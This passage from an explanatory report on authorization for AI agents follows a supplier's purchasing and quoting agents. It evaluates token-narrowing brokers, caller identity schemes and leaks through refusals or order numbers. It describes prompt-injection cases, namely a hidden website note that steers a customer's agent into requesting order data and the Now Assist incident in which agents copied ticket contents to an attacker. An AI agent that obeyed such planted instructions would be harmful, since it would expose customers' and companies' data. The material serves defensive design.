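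Dantuluri and Sundi rated LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of a model. They rated CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting the code, and MCP and the other standards from their reading of the specifications. A separate table in the same paper rates MCP differently on three of the eight requirements, giving it partial credit for replacing keys and withdrawing permission but none for logging. The ratings are therefore rough, but the main finding about the three packages is more reliable because it concerns missing features and agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangChain and LangGraph.

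Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, in about 160 lines of code, that issues narrower tokens at each step and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could take all 8,100 with an ordinary token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

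The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects the test's design, because the broker limits a subagent to its assigned task and the average task contained 1.5 actions. It shows that the code works as intended, but the test didn't measure how well anyone could define such narrow tasks for a real business. The test also didn't use a language model, and the broker isn't public. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They acknowledge that a stolen token still works if the attacker can also present its holder's identity.

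Strict narrowing also causes a problem for request (c). If all authority starts with the caller and can only shrink at each step, the supplier's agent can never read cost prices when acting for customer 88, who had no right to them. This is the direct-access definition of P in another form. Hardy's repaired compiler, which held separate capabilities from the customer and from Tymshare's staff, suggests a solution. The supplier's agent could likewise look up orders with a token limited to customer 88, while the narrow quoting tool read the costs with the supplier's own credential.

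### Callers without an account

All these checks require the supplier to identify the caller. The supplier has accounts for its 200 customers but not for their agents. A purchasing agent could present a token that customer 88 authorized, and the supplier could treat the agent as customer 88. But the supplier would not know what customer 88 had allowed the agent to do. If customer 88 lets its agent spend at most $1,000, the supplier can enforce that limit only if the token includes it.

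A newcomer that wants a quote has no account. In Schwenkschuster and colleagues' scheme, the receiving company's server must refuse a request if it can't identify the subject, and the two companies must already have set up trust, usually by exchanging keys. That is practical with 200 regular customers and a freight carrier, but not with any agent that happens to find the supplier's card. The 2025 version of the A2A specification doesn't solve this, because it requires the called agent to authenticate every request but leaves it to others to decide how the caller gets its credentials.

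*AAuth-Protocol* (2026), proposed in April, would give each agent its own identity, which it would prove with a cryptographic signature. The agent would not need an account at the service it is calling, and the service could grant access by identity alone. A valid signature would show the supplier that today's caller is the same agent as yesterday's, but not that it works for customer 88 or that its owner pays its bills. So the supplier could safely set P for such a caller to little more than public information, such as list prices and delivery times.

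Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organization governs all the agents. In the second, several organizations agree on rules for a shared environment. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The supplier's dealings with its regular customers resemble the second tier, because contracts can settle who may act for whom. A newcomer's agent belongs to the third, where Reid and colleagues expect the available controls to be increasingly beyond any single organization's reach.

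Identifying the wrong caller is worse than identifying none. If the login system mistakes a stranger for customer 89, the stranger gets customer 89's permissions, and every later check approves the stranger's requests as if customer 89 had made them. In the BodySnatcher vulnerability, ServiceNow's login system mistook a stranger for an administrator in this way.

### Instructions from someone else

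Knowing which customer's agent sent a request doesn't tell the supplier who wrote it. If a hidden note on a website leads customer 88's purchasing agent to ask for something, the supplier still receives a message from customer 88's agent. The rule still blocks (b), and it blocks (d) because the new account isn't on customer 88's record. But it allows anything customer 88 may do, so the note's author could have the purchasing agent request the status of all 50 orders and pass on the answers. The supplier can limit this damage to customer 88's own affairs but can't prevent it.

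The danger is greater when the caller has broad rights, as the administrator did in the Now Assist demonstration. Basing the agent's authority on who started the session gave no protection in that case.

A stricter rule would limit the agent to actions that are open to everyone whose text it has read. This may work for a conversation with one customer. Now suppose a manager at the supplier asks for a summary of the day's orders, and the agent reads comments from 30 customers. No order belongs to all 30, so the agent could no longer read any order. The supplier could relax the rule by letting the agent finish the summary and show it only to the manager, but not issue refunds or send messages until a new session begins. That would have stopped the Now Assist agents from copying the second ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket, but the manager would have to start a new session to act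 on anything in the summary.

### What an answer reveals

The rule controls actions, but a permitted action can still disclose information, as a quote does when the markup is fixed. A refusal can also disclose information. If the agent answers "you may not see order 4418", the customer learns that the order exists. A search limited to customer 88's orders avoids this, because it returns the same result for another customer's order as for an unused order number.

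Even the caller's own records can reveal other people's business. If the supplier numbers its orders in sequence, and customer 88 receives number 4417 on 1 March and 5217 on 1 April, the customer can work out that the supplier took about 800 orders in a month. Model Context Protocol recommends random identifiers because attackers can guess predictable ones, and random order numbers would also hide the supplier's sales volume.

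Limits for each caller also depend on callers not sharing the answers they receive. The supplier could allow every customer 20 quotes a day to make its markup harder to work out. But customer 88 bought its purchasing agent from a vendor that may sell the same agent to nine other customers. If the vendor combines all ten customers' answers, it can get 200 quotes a day, even though each customer stays within its limit and the supplier's agent answers every request correctly.
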